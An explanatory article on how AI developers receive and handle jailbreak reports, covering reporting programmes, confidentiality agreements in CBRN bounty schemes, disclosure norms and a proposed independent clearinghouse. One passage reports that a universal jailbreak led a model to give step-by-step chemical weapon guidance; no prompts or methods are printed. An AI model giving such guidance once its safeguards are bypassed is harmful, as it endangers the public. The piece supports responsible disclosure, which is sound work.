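A provider can fix a jailbreak quickly only if it hears about it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that most leading developers make reporting difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes for reporting jailbreaks, but Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, if they have such programmes at all. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products. A user can mark an answer as unsafe but can't explain the method, and gets no confirmation that anyone has read the report.

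SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

Researchers may also worry about breaking the rules, because testing a model for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies. Companies often promise not to take action against people who report ordinary security flaws in good faith, but these promises may not cover jailbreaks.

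Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies have a legal reason to ignore reports, since a record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence. They point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. This shows that OpenAI was concerned about liability, but not that any company has ignored a report because of it.

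People disagree most sharply about the confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's paid CBRN programmes. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed, unless the company consents to publication. The companies have good reason to demand secrecy until a jailbreak is fixed, because publishing it could help someone build a weapon.

But the agreements can keep information from people who need it. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the agreement may bar the researcher from warning the other companies. Governments and the public cannot tell how often such jailbreaks occur or how long repairs take. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first programme to pay for reports of security flaws, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with its product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave work on finding jailbreaks, so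 more open programmes would benefit them too.

Software security researchers have traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company fixed it, and then published. During that time they could privately warn others affected. This practice is harder to apply to jailbreaks, because a small change may make a blocked technique work again, and the original may still work on other companies' models.

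Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after the bypass is fixed or a set period has passed. They could also inform governments and other affected developers. A general description might still give an expert a useful lead, but a novice would struggle to turn it into a working jailbreak.

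Developers can already warn each other through an information-sharing agreement. The Frontier Model Forum announced it in March 2025 and published an update on it in February 2026, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to use the agreement more and to publish how much they use it.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer at once. It would also pay researchers, credit them publicly once the flaw is fixed, and publish how long each developer took. The CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process,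 though developers do not have to take part.

A clearinghouse would hold reports of working jailbreaks for several companies' models, so anyone who broke in could steal many at once. It would need to protect those reports at least as well as the developers do.
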